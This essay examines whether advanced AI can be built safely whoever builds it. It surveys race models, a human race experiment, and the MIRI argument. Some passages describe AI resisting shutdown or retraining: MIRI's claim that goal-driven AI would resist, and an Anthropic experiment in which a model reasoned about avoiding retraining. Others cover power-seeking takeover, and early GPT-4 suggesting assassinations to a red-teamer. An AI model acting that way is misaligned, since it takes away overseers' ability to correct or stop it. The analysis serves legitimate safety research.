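# Whether Advanced AI Can Be Made Safe No Matter Who Builds It

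## What it would mean for AI to be safe whoever builds it

Researchers, companies and governments disagree about how far the safety of advanced artificial intelligence depends on who builds it. A developer is the company, state or group that trains an AI model. A few developers, most of them American and Chinese companies, train the frontier models, which are among the most capable in existence at a given time. Several of those companies hope to build superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. If superintelligence is dangerous only when a careless or ill-meaning group builds it, it makes sense to help a better group build it first. Helping anyone build it is a mistake if it is dangerous whoever the developer is. It may also be that almost any competent group could build it safely with enough time and a sound method, in which case it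 matters rather little which group does.

AI is safe, in the sense used here, if building and using it brings neither a catastrophe nor a loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. A catastrophe means damage large enough to "significantly harm humanity", the threshold used by Krakovna, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind, which is about the right one for this question too. Safety in this sense is separate from who profits from AI or which country gets ahead with it, though talk of an AI race between the United States and China tends to blur the two. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) distinguishes three risks: a country in such a race can fall behind its rival, it can end up in a war, or humanity as a whole, including the winner of the race, can lose control to the AI.

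Worries about losing control of AI are mostly about alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals and hold to the values its developers intend, whether or not those goals are good.

### Four ways a developer can matter

An AI's safety can depend on its developer's technical knowledge, willingness to spend on safety, pressure from rivals, and goals for the AI. People who say it matters who builds AI often have just one of these in mind, and each calls for a different remedy.

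Know-how is the easiest part of AI safety to pass on. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) said that no one yet knew how to train very powerful AI systems to be reliably helpful, honest and harmless. But if one developer finds out, others can learn it. In *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction* (2023), Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, describes the ideal discovery as a technique that still works on systems far beyond human ability and takes few extra resources to apply. He does not expect one soon. With such a technique, a developer could be safe without being especially careful, and Karnofsky deliberately uses "safe actors" to include developers who are safe mostly by luck or because alignment turned out to need few resources. Rendall and colleagues argue more modestly that sharing safety research raises the chance that whoever first deploys superintelligence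 will know how to align it.

Knowing how to make AI safe does not help if the developer will not commit the computing power, staff and time to do it. Self-interest probably motivates developers to do this, up to a point. Aschenbrenner (2023), in *Want to win the AGI race?*, argued that because society cares about safety, the ability to align an AI may be what limits its deployment, so even someone who only wants to win has a reason to solve alignment. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is usually taken to mean AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as the most competent people.) But Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, describe a "dangerous valley" in which a system is safe enough for its developer to gain by releasing it but not safe enough for the release to benefit everyone else. This can happen because the developer collects the revenue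 but bears only part of the harm from a disaster. Getting across the valley requires either a developer that cares about the harm to others or an outside body that makes it take that harm into account.

Outsiders have a hard time telling which developers are willing to make their AI safe. They can read a developer's safety framework, its published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it does when it finds them. They can also ask for a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use, or consult third-party evaluators, outside organisations that test the developer's models or check its safety practices. But none of this establishes what the developer's leaders will do under pressure. Karnofsky's *Playbook* notes that until AI systems are dangerous enough to threaten everyone, a company can nearly always argue that it must move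 fast and raise money now in order to do good later.

That pressure comes largely from rivals. In a race, each developer gains by arriving first and loses time by taking precautions. *The AGI race and existential risk*, a University of Chicago working paper, models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, when the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and success by any firm is more likely to end in disaster. Past a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. A developer's caution may therefore depend partly on its situation. The same company might spend a year on checks if it led by two years, but only a weekend if it led by two weeks. Caution by the leader may also not be enough. Rendall and colleagues warn that the least cautious developer could determine the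 outcome for everyone, and they cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI programmes in 37 countries, several of them led by people who dismissed safety concerns.

A developer's aims differ in kind from the other three factors. Better methods, bigger budgets and more time help make an AI do what its developer intends, but they don't stop a developer that intends harm.

### Three answers

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has given the best-known case for having the right developer build advanced AI first. In a 2024 essay that Rendall and colleagues discuss, he argues that this developer is the United States. A "healthy lead" over China would let Washington use part of that lead to work on alignment when it became urgent, and then negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength. Anthropic's strategy of doing safety research at the frontier applies a similar idea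 to a single company. The argument holds only if the leader has a large enough lead and is willing to use it for safety. Rendall and colleagues doubt both conditions, because China might attack before accepting permanent inferiority, and a government that has fought for dominance may not care to slow down once it has it. They add that an American monopoly on superintelligence could also empower a dictator at home.

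If Scott Alexander is right in *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, coming first in AI matters most when even a careful winner is most likely to fail. He points out that nobody "won" electricity or the car in a way that let them rule the world, and every developed country has both. A lead of a few months becomes decisive only if AI goes through something like rapid recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human work. Developers would then also have the least chance to find and fix faults between versions.

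Fewer people hold the pure view that any developer could build advanced AI safely under the right conditions. Karnofsky (2021), in *How to make the best of the most important century?*, describes the ideal as everyone able to build such AI having time to do so safely, without a rush. He contrasts this "caution" frame, which concerns how and when AI is built, with a "competition" frame, which concerns who builds it, and gives serious weight to both. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, comes closer to a full statement of the view. Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% if strong international cooperation buys about ten years for safety work, and at 75% if hardly anyone makes an effort. The scenarios in between involve a US government that secures one to three years, a leading company with two to nine months to spend, and a small team inside a company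 that mostly does not care. These estimates are one researcher's judgements, and they mix time with willingness. Still, the plans differ by time and political will rather than by which company builds the AI, and the risk estimates differ by 68 percentage points between the best and worst cases. However, Greenblatt advises working on the company-level plans, where leaders and staff make a good deal of difference.

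Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares hold in *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead and make sure good guys have the lead?* (2025) that no developer can make superintelligence safe with present techniques. They write that "it doesn't matter whether the 'good guys' or the 'bad guys' build superintelligence", because neither would get an AI that does what they intend.

### Why the difficulty of alignment matters

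These people disagree about a technical fact as well as about companies and governments. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that either a careful or a careless developer could be first to build superintelligence, and that each one's chance of causing a disaster depends on how hard alignment turns out to be.

| Difficulty of alignment (invented figures) | Careful developer | Careless developer | Difference |
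|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1% | 3% | 2 points |
| Middling | 10% | 60% | 50 points |
| Very hard | 95% | 99% | 4 points |

If alignment is easy, the careless developer triples the risk, but the risk stays small. If it is very hard, care lowers the chance of disaster by only four percentage points, and disaster is likely either way. The choice of developer makes a large difference only in the middle case. Someone who thinks the three cases equally likely should expect a 35% chance of disaster from the careful developer and 54% from the careless one, with nearly all of that gap coming from the middle case. So two people who disagree about whether to back a careful company may have the same opinion of the company but disagree about how hard alignment is.

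The middle row is not enough to justify backing the careful company, either. Suppose the two developers have even chances of being first, so that the overall risk in the middling case is 35%. A donor who raises the careful developer's chances to 60% lowers the risk to 30%. But if the money also makes both developers hurry, and hurrying adds more than five percentage points to each one's risk, the donation does more harm than good. With even chances again, a cheap safety method that cut the careless developer's risk from 60% to 12% and left the careful one's unchanged would lower the overall risk to 11%, and it would hardly matter who was first.

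Anthropic reasons about its own role in much the same way, but without numbers. In its optimistic scenarios, existing techniques are largely sufficient, and the company says the stakes of its work are much lower. In the intermediate scenarios, disaster is a real possibility that a large scientific effort can prevent, and Anthropic expects safety research to matter most in these. In the pessimistic scenarios, the problem is essentially unsolvable and nobody should build very advanced AI. Because Anthropic was founded to do safety work, it has an obvious interest in the intermediate scenarios being true, though that doesn't show they are false.

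Karnofsky has made the related point that alignment is a matter of degree. If fairly basic measures could make early human-level systems aligned enough, then a lab that focuses more on alignment and invests more in those measures may get a better result than its competitor, so it can matter which lab is first. Karnofsky has a stake in this question. The *Playbook* discloses Karnofsky's marriage to Anthropic's president, who owned significant equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI, and by the time of a 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, Karnofsky worked at Anthropic too. The point seems sound, but it describes the case in the middle row of the table and gives no reason to think we are in that case.

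Others disagree about this too. Karnofsky's 2021 essay reports an informal survey of about 117 people working on long-term AI risk. Their estimates of the chance that alignment failures would drastically worsen the future ranged from below 5% to above 95%, with answers just about everywhere in between. Models have improved enormously since then, but the disagreement remains. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which began as an internal document at Anthropic, grants that most current language models are pretty well aligned but still calls the problem unsolved. Both can be true if the hard part begins with systems that people can no longer check. Anthropic compares this to chess, where a grandmaster easily spots a novice's bad moves but a novice has little hope of spotting a grandmaster's. Anthropic also concedes that the worst scenarios might look like the best ones until very powerful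 systems exist. If so, good behaviour from today's models is weaker evidence for the easy row than it appears.

### When the AI does what its developer wants

The example so far covers only failures of alignment. When alignment succeeds, the developer's aims matter again, because an AI that reliably obeys its developer will carry out whatever the developer has in mind. Guest and colleagues call this the "bad principal problem", the principal being whoever the AI is aligned with. They note that alignment with the developer also prevents some misuse, because a chatbot that follows its developer's rules will refuse a stranger who asks for help with a bioweapon. An early version of OpenAI's GPT-4, not yet trained to avoid harm, illustrates the problem. When an outside tester posing as an anti-AI radical asked for help, the model complied and suggested ways to assassinate named leaders in the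 field. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, extend the problem beyond developers, because a user can remove the developer's safeguards and become the principal.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that AGI, which they define strongly enough that it amounts to superintelligence, could be dangerous whether or not it is aligned. A misaligned AGI may seek power for itself, because power is useful for almost any goal, while an aligned one may give the people who control it more power than anyone can be trusted with. They think this dilemma can be escaped, since some ways of aligning AI need not, in principle, make misuse easier. But they judge that many current techniques plausibly do, and they look to good governance in particular to limit the damage.

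Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two developers are equally careful, but one has a 1% chance of turning an obedient AI to catastrophic ends and the other has a 50% chance. If alignment is easy, the total risk is about 2% with the first and about 50% with the second. If alignment is very hard, the totals are about 95% and 97.5%, because the AI will probably not obey either developer. So when the worry is developers' aims, who builds the AI matters most if alignment is easy, which is the opposite of what the table seemed to show.

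Alexander thinks people worry too much about who controls a superintelligence. If it stays aligned, whoever controls it will have so much to hand out, and so little to fear from a revolt, that any ruler who is not a sadist could let everyone live well. He therefore thinks that putting one country or company in control rather than another is not worth lowering humanity's chance of survival. That ranking of dangers is reasonable if the alternative really is extinction, but the argument assumes a ruler whose rivals have already lost. Herd (2024), in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, considers the period before that, when AI that follows human orders has spread to many holders and will soon be able to improve itself. Each holder then has to fear that another will strike first, because the first to attack probably wins. Unless someone stops the AI from spreading, the first developer's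 good intentions protect people only as long as later holders share them, but keeping the AI in very few hands concentrates power.

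## A race among identical developers: the Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model

Competition could make AI dangerous even if every developer had the same aims and disliked disaster equally. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a small mathematical model of a race among such developers, and researchers have since built many models to extend or dispute it. The teams differ only in capability, which depends on luck.

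### How the race works

In the model, n teams race to build an AI. Each draws a capability c at random, with every value between 0 and μ equally likely, and chooses a level of safety precautions s between 0 (none) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. If the winning team chose precautions s, its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

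The number μ sets how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. If μ is 10, a team that drops all its precautions gains one point in a race where capabilities range over ten points, which seldom changes who wins. If μ is 0.1, capabilities range over only a tenth of a point, so a team that drops all its precautions nearly always beats a more capable team that keeps them.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds. Armstrong and colleagues call e "enmity". At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who succeeds, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

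They then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice. In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real state of AI research in 2013, when groups knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was.

Since the teams are alike, they all choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Now suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning goes up by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e, because the AI works with probability s and a success of its own is worth e more than a rival's. So the team gains εse/μ. On the other side, it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has just added ε to the chance of disaster, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting corners when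 the gain equals the cost, and that happens at

s = μ/(en),

or at s = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. The chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero once s reaches 1.

With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams each choose s = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, each chooses 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. The two teams would each prefer that both took full precautions, because each would then have an expected payoff of 0.5 instead of 0.25. But if either took full precautions, the other could gain by taking slightly fewer.

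With two teams, lowering enmity (e) to 0.5 raises s to 1 and eliminates the risk. Doubling μ to 2 while leaving e at 1 does the same, because cutting corners then adds too little speed to be worthwhile.

### Why knowing more can make things worse

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability (private information) and for teams that know everyone's (public information). Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

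| Race | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, μ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, μ = 1, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, μ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, μ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

With private information, a team of capability x chooses a safety level of s = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. For two teams at full enmity, that is half the team's capability. A weak team chooses little safety because it knows it can win only by taking risks. Strong teams don't offset this with extra safety. In the first row of the table, even the strongest possible team, with a capability of 1, chooses 0.5, the same level every team chose with no information. The winner's capability averages two-thirds, so its safety averages one-third, and disaster follows 67% of the time.

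With public information, the leader's safety level depends on the gap between the best team and the second best. For example, if e = 1 and the leader is 0.3 ahead, a leader that chose a safety level of 0.5 could lose to a runner-up that chose just under 0.2. The runner-up would take that risk because a nearly 20% chance of success is better than losing, which is worth nothing to it. The leader can prevent this only by lowering its safety level to 0.3. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by e, again up to 1. The average gap between the top two of n teams is μ/(n + 1), so with more teams the lead is usually smaller and the leader takes fewer precautions.

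Adding teams increases the risk whenever teams have no information or public information, provided there is some risk already. With private information, adding teams can lower the risk if capability matters enough. At μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team rarely beats four others.

The result about information is the most surprising one in the paper, and probably the least secure. In the 2013 model, the team with the higher score always wins, however small the margin. Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, let chance affect the outcome too. Teams that find they are close together still cut corners on safety, while teams that find they are far apart feel less pressure to do so. Once a tiny lead no longer settles the race, the second effect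 often outweighs the first, so public information is often safer than private information. Their model seems the better guide, because real AI development is noisy and has several routes to progress. They also let a losing team's AI cause harm, which makes the race more dangerous, partly because each team can rely on the others' precautions.

### Adding a team with a different character

No team in the 2013 model is inherently less careful than another. When the teams have no information, they all choose the same precautions, so the risk of disaster is the same whichever team wins, and it can be above 50%. Spending money to help a favourite win would therefore be a waste. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge, building trust between them, and steering research towards approaches in which taking risks gives a team little advantage.

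A developer's character can matter in such a race. The model leaves character out by making the teams identical, but we can add an unusual team and recalculate the risk. Take the two-team race with no information, μ = 1 and e = 1, where the risk was 50%. If one team always takes full precautions, and the other knows this, the other's best level of precaution rises from 0.5 to about 0.82. The careful team wins a third of the time and the overall risk is 12%. If one team instead takes no precautions, the other's best level falls to 0.33 and the overall risk is 93%.

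One developer's character can move the risk from 12% to 93%, partly because of how the rival responds. The careful team's expected payoff is also higher than in the ordinary race, at 0.33 instead of 0.25. But this requires the rival to believe that the team will stay careful. Once the rival has settled on 0.82, the careful team could do better still by quietly dropping to about 0.7, and a rival that expects this will not settle on 0.82.

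### What if full precautions are not enough?

A team that chooses s = 1 has no chance of causing a disaster, so any team in the model could build AI safely if it were willing to move more slowly. The model is therefore a mathematical version of the view that any developer could build AI safely under the right conditions. Yudkowsky and Soares would reject the model's assumption that a team can choose to be completely safe, because they think no developer can build AI safely with present techniques.

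Suppose instead that full precautions work only 60% of the time, and that lesser precautions are proportionally weaker. Every payoff shrinks by the same factor, so the teams choose the same s as before. The risk in the basic two-team race rises from 50% to 70%, and the two zeros in the table become 40%. If full precautions work only 5% of the time, the chance of disaster is 97.5% in the basic race and 95% in a race where both teams take every precaution. Removing the pressure to hurry therefore greatly reduces the risk only if there is a safe way to build AI.

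### More firms and more money

Unlike the 2013 model, *The AGI race and existential risk*, a 2026 working paper by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, gives each firm a budget to split between speed and safety. More firms make this race more dangerous too, and past a critical number, firms race even for an AGI with negative expected value.

Dziuda explains why firms might join a race they would all prefer nobody ran. In an account by UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's school of public policy, she argues that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". Suppose that a safe AGI is worth 1 to the firm that builds it and nothing to the others, that a disaster costs every firm 4, and that the chance of disaster is 30%. Even the winner can expect only 0.7 − 1.2, or −0.5,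 so each firm would prefer that nobody built it. But a firm that drops out still expects to lose 1.2, while one of ten equal firms expects to lose 1.13 by staying in, so it stays. The example assumes that one firm's exit leaves the risk unchanged, which is roughly right when there are many firms but wrong when there are only two.

Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but its effect on risk depends on the number of firms. Below the critical number, extra resources can make the race safer because firms can spend more on safety as well as speed. Above it, extra resources make the race more dangerous. A limit on computing power could therefore reduce the risk when there are many firms but increase it when there are few. Dziuda suggests combining measures that keep the number of competitors down with support for those that remain.

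Two other policies work by changing what rivals expect. If one firm can convincingly commit to going slowly, the others should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. A government project that put safety ahead of speed could have a similar effect on private firms. In both cases it does matter who is in the race, because one participant with different priorities or a binding commitment changes how everyone behaves. Firms in the model also have a selfish reason to ask for regulation, since common rules relieve the pressure to cut corners. A company's call for regulation is therefore weak evidence that it would be careful without rules.

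Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, found nearly the opposite of the claim that more competitors mean more danger, a year before co-writing the paper above. The players in that model compete by engaging in an unsafe activity, and everyone's survival is at risk if the activity passes an unknown threshold. The danger arises once there are two competitors, and adding more reduces the recklessness. The players all end up choosing the same level of activity, even if they value the prize differently, but the most reckless player alone determines which levels can be an equilibrium. An observer who saw developers behaving identically might therefore wrongly conclude that their characters were irrelevant.

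In Choi, Jeon and Menicucci's *AI Safety and Competition* (2026), competition can lead firms to deploy too early, to gain the advantage of being first, or to wait too long, to learn from a rival's experiments. Premature deployment is more likely when the firms' technologies are similar. The advice to have fewer developers therefore depends on details of the race that nobody has measured well, but the advice to reduce the rewards of coming first seems more robust.

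### How people behave in a race

The models assume that players calculate perfectly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired people online to see what they would actually do. They recruited 471 people and analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 of them. Each player ran an imaginary company and chose between safe and unsafe development in every round. A safe choice moved the company forward one step. An unsafe choice moved it forward 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

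Whoever had gone furthest at the end won 100 units, worth £2. But the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this grew with the share of rounds in which the winner had played unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Players chose the unsafe option 64% of the time when the maximum was 10%, and 56% of the time in each of the other two groups. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that people's general appetite for risk, measured with a choice of gambles, would be linked to how they played. The data supported neither prediction.

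Of the other patterns the researchers looked for, the clearest was a response to the opponent. If the opponent had just played unsafe, a player's odds of doing so were 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on the statistical model. The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players had played safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third in one version of the analysis, a barely significant result. In another version the increase was about a quarter and was not statistically significant. Among players who had just played unsafe, the estimates suggest the opposite, with those ahead slightly more likely to do it again.

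These patterns fit the idea that the state of the race affects safety more than the racers' attitudes to risk do. Still, individual differences had some effect, since players who began with an unsafe choice were somewhat more likely to make unsafe choices later. The setback affected only the winner, whereas an AI catastrophe would affect everyone. Every player also had a rival, so the experiment cannot show whether people would have been more careful without one. It provides first evidence about behaviour in such races, but the stakes were small, and AI companies can base their decisions on much more information than an anonymous opponent's last move.

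### Why a worse disaster might not slow the race

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that even the risk of a severe disaster won't make developers hold back if the disaster would hit all of them equally. In Tan's model, two rivals, either countries or companies, are close to deploying AGI. Deploying first is worth V, and deploying costs I. The AGI is safe with probability π, and if it isn't, each side loses D. If the winner takes everything, the leader's payoff is πV − (1 − π)D − I, and the follower's is −(1 − π)D.

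A player faces the same expected loss from disaster whether it leads or follows, so that loss cancels out when it compares the two. Leading is better than following once V is above I/π, whatever the value of D. But deploying has a positive expected payoff only when V is above (I + (1 − π)D)/π. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region". For example, if I is 10, π is 80% and D is 100, a player will deploy once the prize is worth more than 12.5, but the expected payoff is negative until the prize reaches 37.5. If D doubles to 200, the second threshold rises to 62.5 and the first doesn't change.

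Developers who trust themselves more than their rivals behave even worse. Suppose a player thinks its own AI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has only a 75% chance. With D at 100, it will now deploy once the prize is worth 6.25, because it believes that getting there first protects everyone. The more it fears disaster, the lower this threshold falls. People who back a careful developer reason the same way, and in Tan's model this reasoning speeds up the race even when the belief is true. If both players believe their own AI is the safer one, at least one of them must be wrong.

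Tan's first remedy is a penalty that falls only on the player who deploys. Each of the two players loses D in a disaster, so the penalty must be at least 2D to make the deployer wait until deployment is worthwhile for both players together. Tan accepts that nobody could put up twice the loss from global ruin, but a smaller sum would still delay deployment somewhat. No one could collect the money after an extinction, so the developer would post it in advance and forfeit it for deploying without an independent safety certificate. The penalty in the equations is slightly different, because the developer pays it only if its AI turns out to be misaligned. The figure of 2D also leaves out the losses of everyone except the two players.

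The other remedy is to share the prize. With the same invented figures, guaranteeing the loser 40% of it would delay deployment as much as a penalty of 200 would. Tan thinks the two should go together, because even a large fine may not deter a developer who believes that losing the race means losing everything.

The cancellation depends on the assumption in Tan's model that if a player waits, the rival deploys at once with the same chance of disaster, so waiting achieves nothing. If the rival would wait too, both could use the time for safety research, and the size of the disaster would matter again.

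### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

People who favour racing often treat the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) calls this view central to the case for racing and rejects it. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, shows with a short calculation that whether the race is one depends on the chance of doom.

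Suppose winning is worth 1, losing to a rival is worth −1, doom is worth −9 to everyone, and nothing changes if both sides pause. If both build, each has an even chance of being first. One side's expected payoffs are as follows.

| What the two sides do | Chance of doom 5% | Chance of doom 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0 | 0 |
| It builds, the rival pauses | 0.5 | −1 |
| Both build | −0.45 | −1.8 |
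| It pauses, the rival builds | −1.4 | −2.6 |

At 5%, building is better whatever the rival does, and the race is a prisoner's dilemma. At 20%, building is better only if the rival builds. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but will each settle for a rabbit if they expect the other to give up. If each side expects the other to pause, neither has a reason to build.

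The change comes when building alone has an expected value of zero. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, this happens at a 10% chance of doom. If doom is 99 times as bad, it happens at 1%. How bad it would be to lose the race does not affect this threshold. One reader of the essay objected that some leaders might value winning very highly because superintelligence could save them from ageing and death, which would raise the threshold.

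The arithmetic is right, and it corrects a common mistake. It is weaker evidence that a pause would hold, because a pause requires both sides to believe that the risk is high. If one government puts the chance of doom at 5% and the other at 20%, the first will build anyway, and the second will build because it knows this. Developers' beliefs about the risk therefore matter as much as their willingness to cooperate. Tan objects that models in which both sides can restrain themselves, such as a 2025 one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, describe the choice before a race has begun, while the present race is already under way.

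Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that respond to each other over time. Each can speed up or pause at any moment while safety research advances at a steady rate, and a disaster becomes possible once the leading AI exceeds what safety research can handle. When the danger is low, racing is the only equilibrium of the kind they mainly study. When it is high, keeping pace with safety research is the only one, and in between the firms can settle into either. A safe pace is harder to sustain if firms can hide their progress until they deploy, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. This is another reason to doubt that ignorance is safest, since the teams in the 2013 model choose once and cannot respond to each other.

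Trust also affects whether developers stop. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026) opens with the World Economic Forum of January 2026, where Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would advocate a pause if every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed that this would be better, but said that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. In the paper's model, a firm facing high risk wants to stop if and only if its rival stops. If news of a stop travels slowly enough, both firms may continue forever. If each firm thinks it likely enough that the other will never stop, every equilibrium ends in disaster, even when both are willing to stop.

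Young (2025), in *Who's Driving?*, goes further than any of these and suggests that who controls AGI might matter less than how people handle the fight for control. Young compares developers to passengers who crash a car by struggling over the steering wheel. The struggle could end in disaster before anyone builds AGI, for instance if a country attacked a rival's project that seemed close to succeeding. Young proposes a consortium whose members would register their plans before large training runs and share their models with one another. A member would lose access within 72 hours of a verified breach of the rules.

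Young sketches a proof that such cooperation can last if shared knowledge grows fast enough, inspections are cheap enough and punishments are severe enough. But the formula for the developers' payoffs has no term for a catastrophe. A rival's progress lowers a developer's payoff, and shared knowledge raises it. The proof therefore addresses when sharing research benefits developers, and it can't be used to compare the danger of developers fighting for control of AI with the danger of a bad developer having control.

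## The argument that no developer can build superintelligence safely

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think that, at least with today's methods, a developer cannot make superintelligence safer by spending more time or money on it. Most models of an AI race assume that developers can make their AI safer this way. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that if any group anywhere builds superintelligence with anything like present techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, and Soares is its president. MIRI's *The Problem* gives a shorter version of the same case.

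### The argument in four premises

1. Developers grow AI models instead of designing them. They write a learning algorithm, which adjusts billions of numbers inside the model, and nobody can read from those numbers why the model does what it does.
2. Training does not fix what a model will come to want. It rewards behaviour, and many different goals can lead to the same behaviour.
3. The worst failures appear only at high capability. An AI that would lose a conflict with people has reason to behave well, whatever its goals are.
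4. There is no second try. If a superintelligence has the wrong goals, nobody survives to correct them.

The argument also assumes that a superintelligence would pursue goals persistently and could defeat humanity. MIRI argues that long, difficult work keeps running into obstacles, so only a system that adjusts its plans and carries on will finish it. The chess program Stockfish does this in a small way, since it changes its plan whenever an opponent blocks it but keeps trying to win. An AI that worked like this in the wider world would resist attempts to shut it down or retrain it, because either would make its goal less likely. To explain how a superintelligence could defeat humanity, MIRI pictures a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times as fast as people do, and so get through nearly two hundred years of thinking every week.

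MIRI supports the claim about training with a comparison to evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever left more descendants, but it produced people who care about other things too, such as eating sugar and fat. Those tastes led our ancestors to nourishing food but now lead us to junk food. An AI's goals might likewise lead it to act as its developer wishes throughout training but not later, when it has options it never had before.

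If this is right, one developer can hardly do better than another. Good intentions don't help if nobody knows how to build them into the AI. Extra testing doesn't help much if every test takes place before the AI could win a conflict. MIRI compares such tests to giving people power in a board game, while they know you are watching, to find out whether they would abuse real power. It therefore expects the same result whether the developer is a company, a military, a democracy or a dictatorship.

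A developer could still choose not to build superintelligence, though MIRI points out that this wouldn't stop a less cautious developer from building it. MIRI also accuses the companies of making only minimal efforts on alignment, but this complaint would have little point if effort never made a difference. MIRI answers that even a well-funded crash programme would probably fail, because too few people can tell a sound proposal from a fatal one. However, the number of people who can do so could grow.

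MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments act soon and aggressively. For the argument's four premises to support that figure, each would need a probability above 97% if they were independent and all had to hold. At 80% each, the chance that all four hold would be 41%. This is only a rough check, because the premises are not independent and a disaster could come about in some other way. Still, it helps explain how someone can find every step plausible and reject the conclusion. The main objection in *Book Review*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, is that Yudkowsky and Soares show that various things could happen and then write as if they certainly will.

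### Is current training nearly enough?

Some researchers think alignment is turning out to be easier than they had feared. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* describes two of them. Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit an AI safety job because there seemed to be no point in more speculative alignment work. David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, once put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 40–50%, but later lowered the estimate to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. One of Garriga-Alonso's reasons is that language models come to understand human values fairly well in their initial training, when they learn to predict vast amounts of human writing. In 2019, leading researchers were still debating whether AI could ever understand human values.

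Yudkowsky and Soares accept that training AI on human writing helps, but they don't think it helps much. On the book's website, *If AIs are trained on human data* compares the task to getting a million monkeys with typewriters to produce the works of Shakespeare. The monkeys are enormously more likely to succeed if you ask only for the first act of *Hamlet* and correct their typing errors, but they will still fail. A model can learn what kindness is without having any tendency to be kind. Elsewhere on the site, they call a chatbot's pleasant behaviour a mask over something that isn't very human.

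*Book Review* takes the opposite view, because developers choose the data and do the training. Most training tasks require the model to follow a person's instructions, so if a model developed one overall goal, that goal would most likely be to follow instructions. The essay also disputes the book's use of an Anthropic experiment in which a model reasoned about how to avoid retraining. The researchers had first trained the model to be honest, helpful and harmless, and it then resisted being trained to be harmful. This result is poor evidence that training produces alien goals, but better evidence that a model may resist correction, which would be a serious problem if its first goals were wrong.

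The AI researcher Quintin Pope criticized the comparison with evolution two years before the book, in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023). Evolution shaped brains only indirectly, through genes that lay down a rough layout and a set of reward signals, and each brain then learned from its own experience. AI training adjusts the network itself, so Pope thinks learning within one lifetime is the better comparison. He argues that people came to like ice cream because they ate it and found it rewarding. Developers who don't want an AI to acquire an equivalent taste can avoid rewarding the behavior that would lead to it in training.

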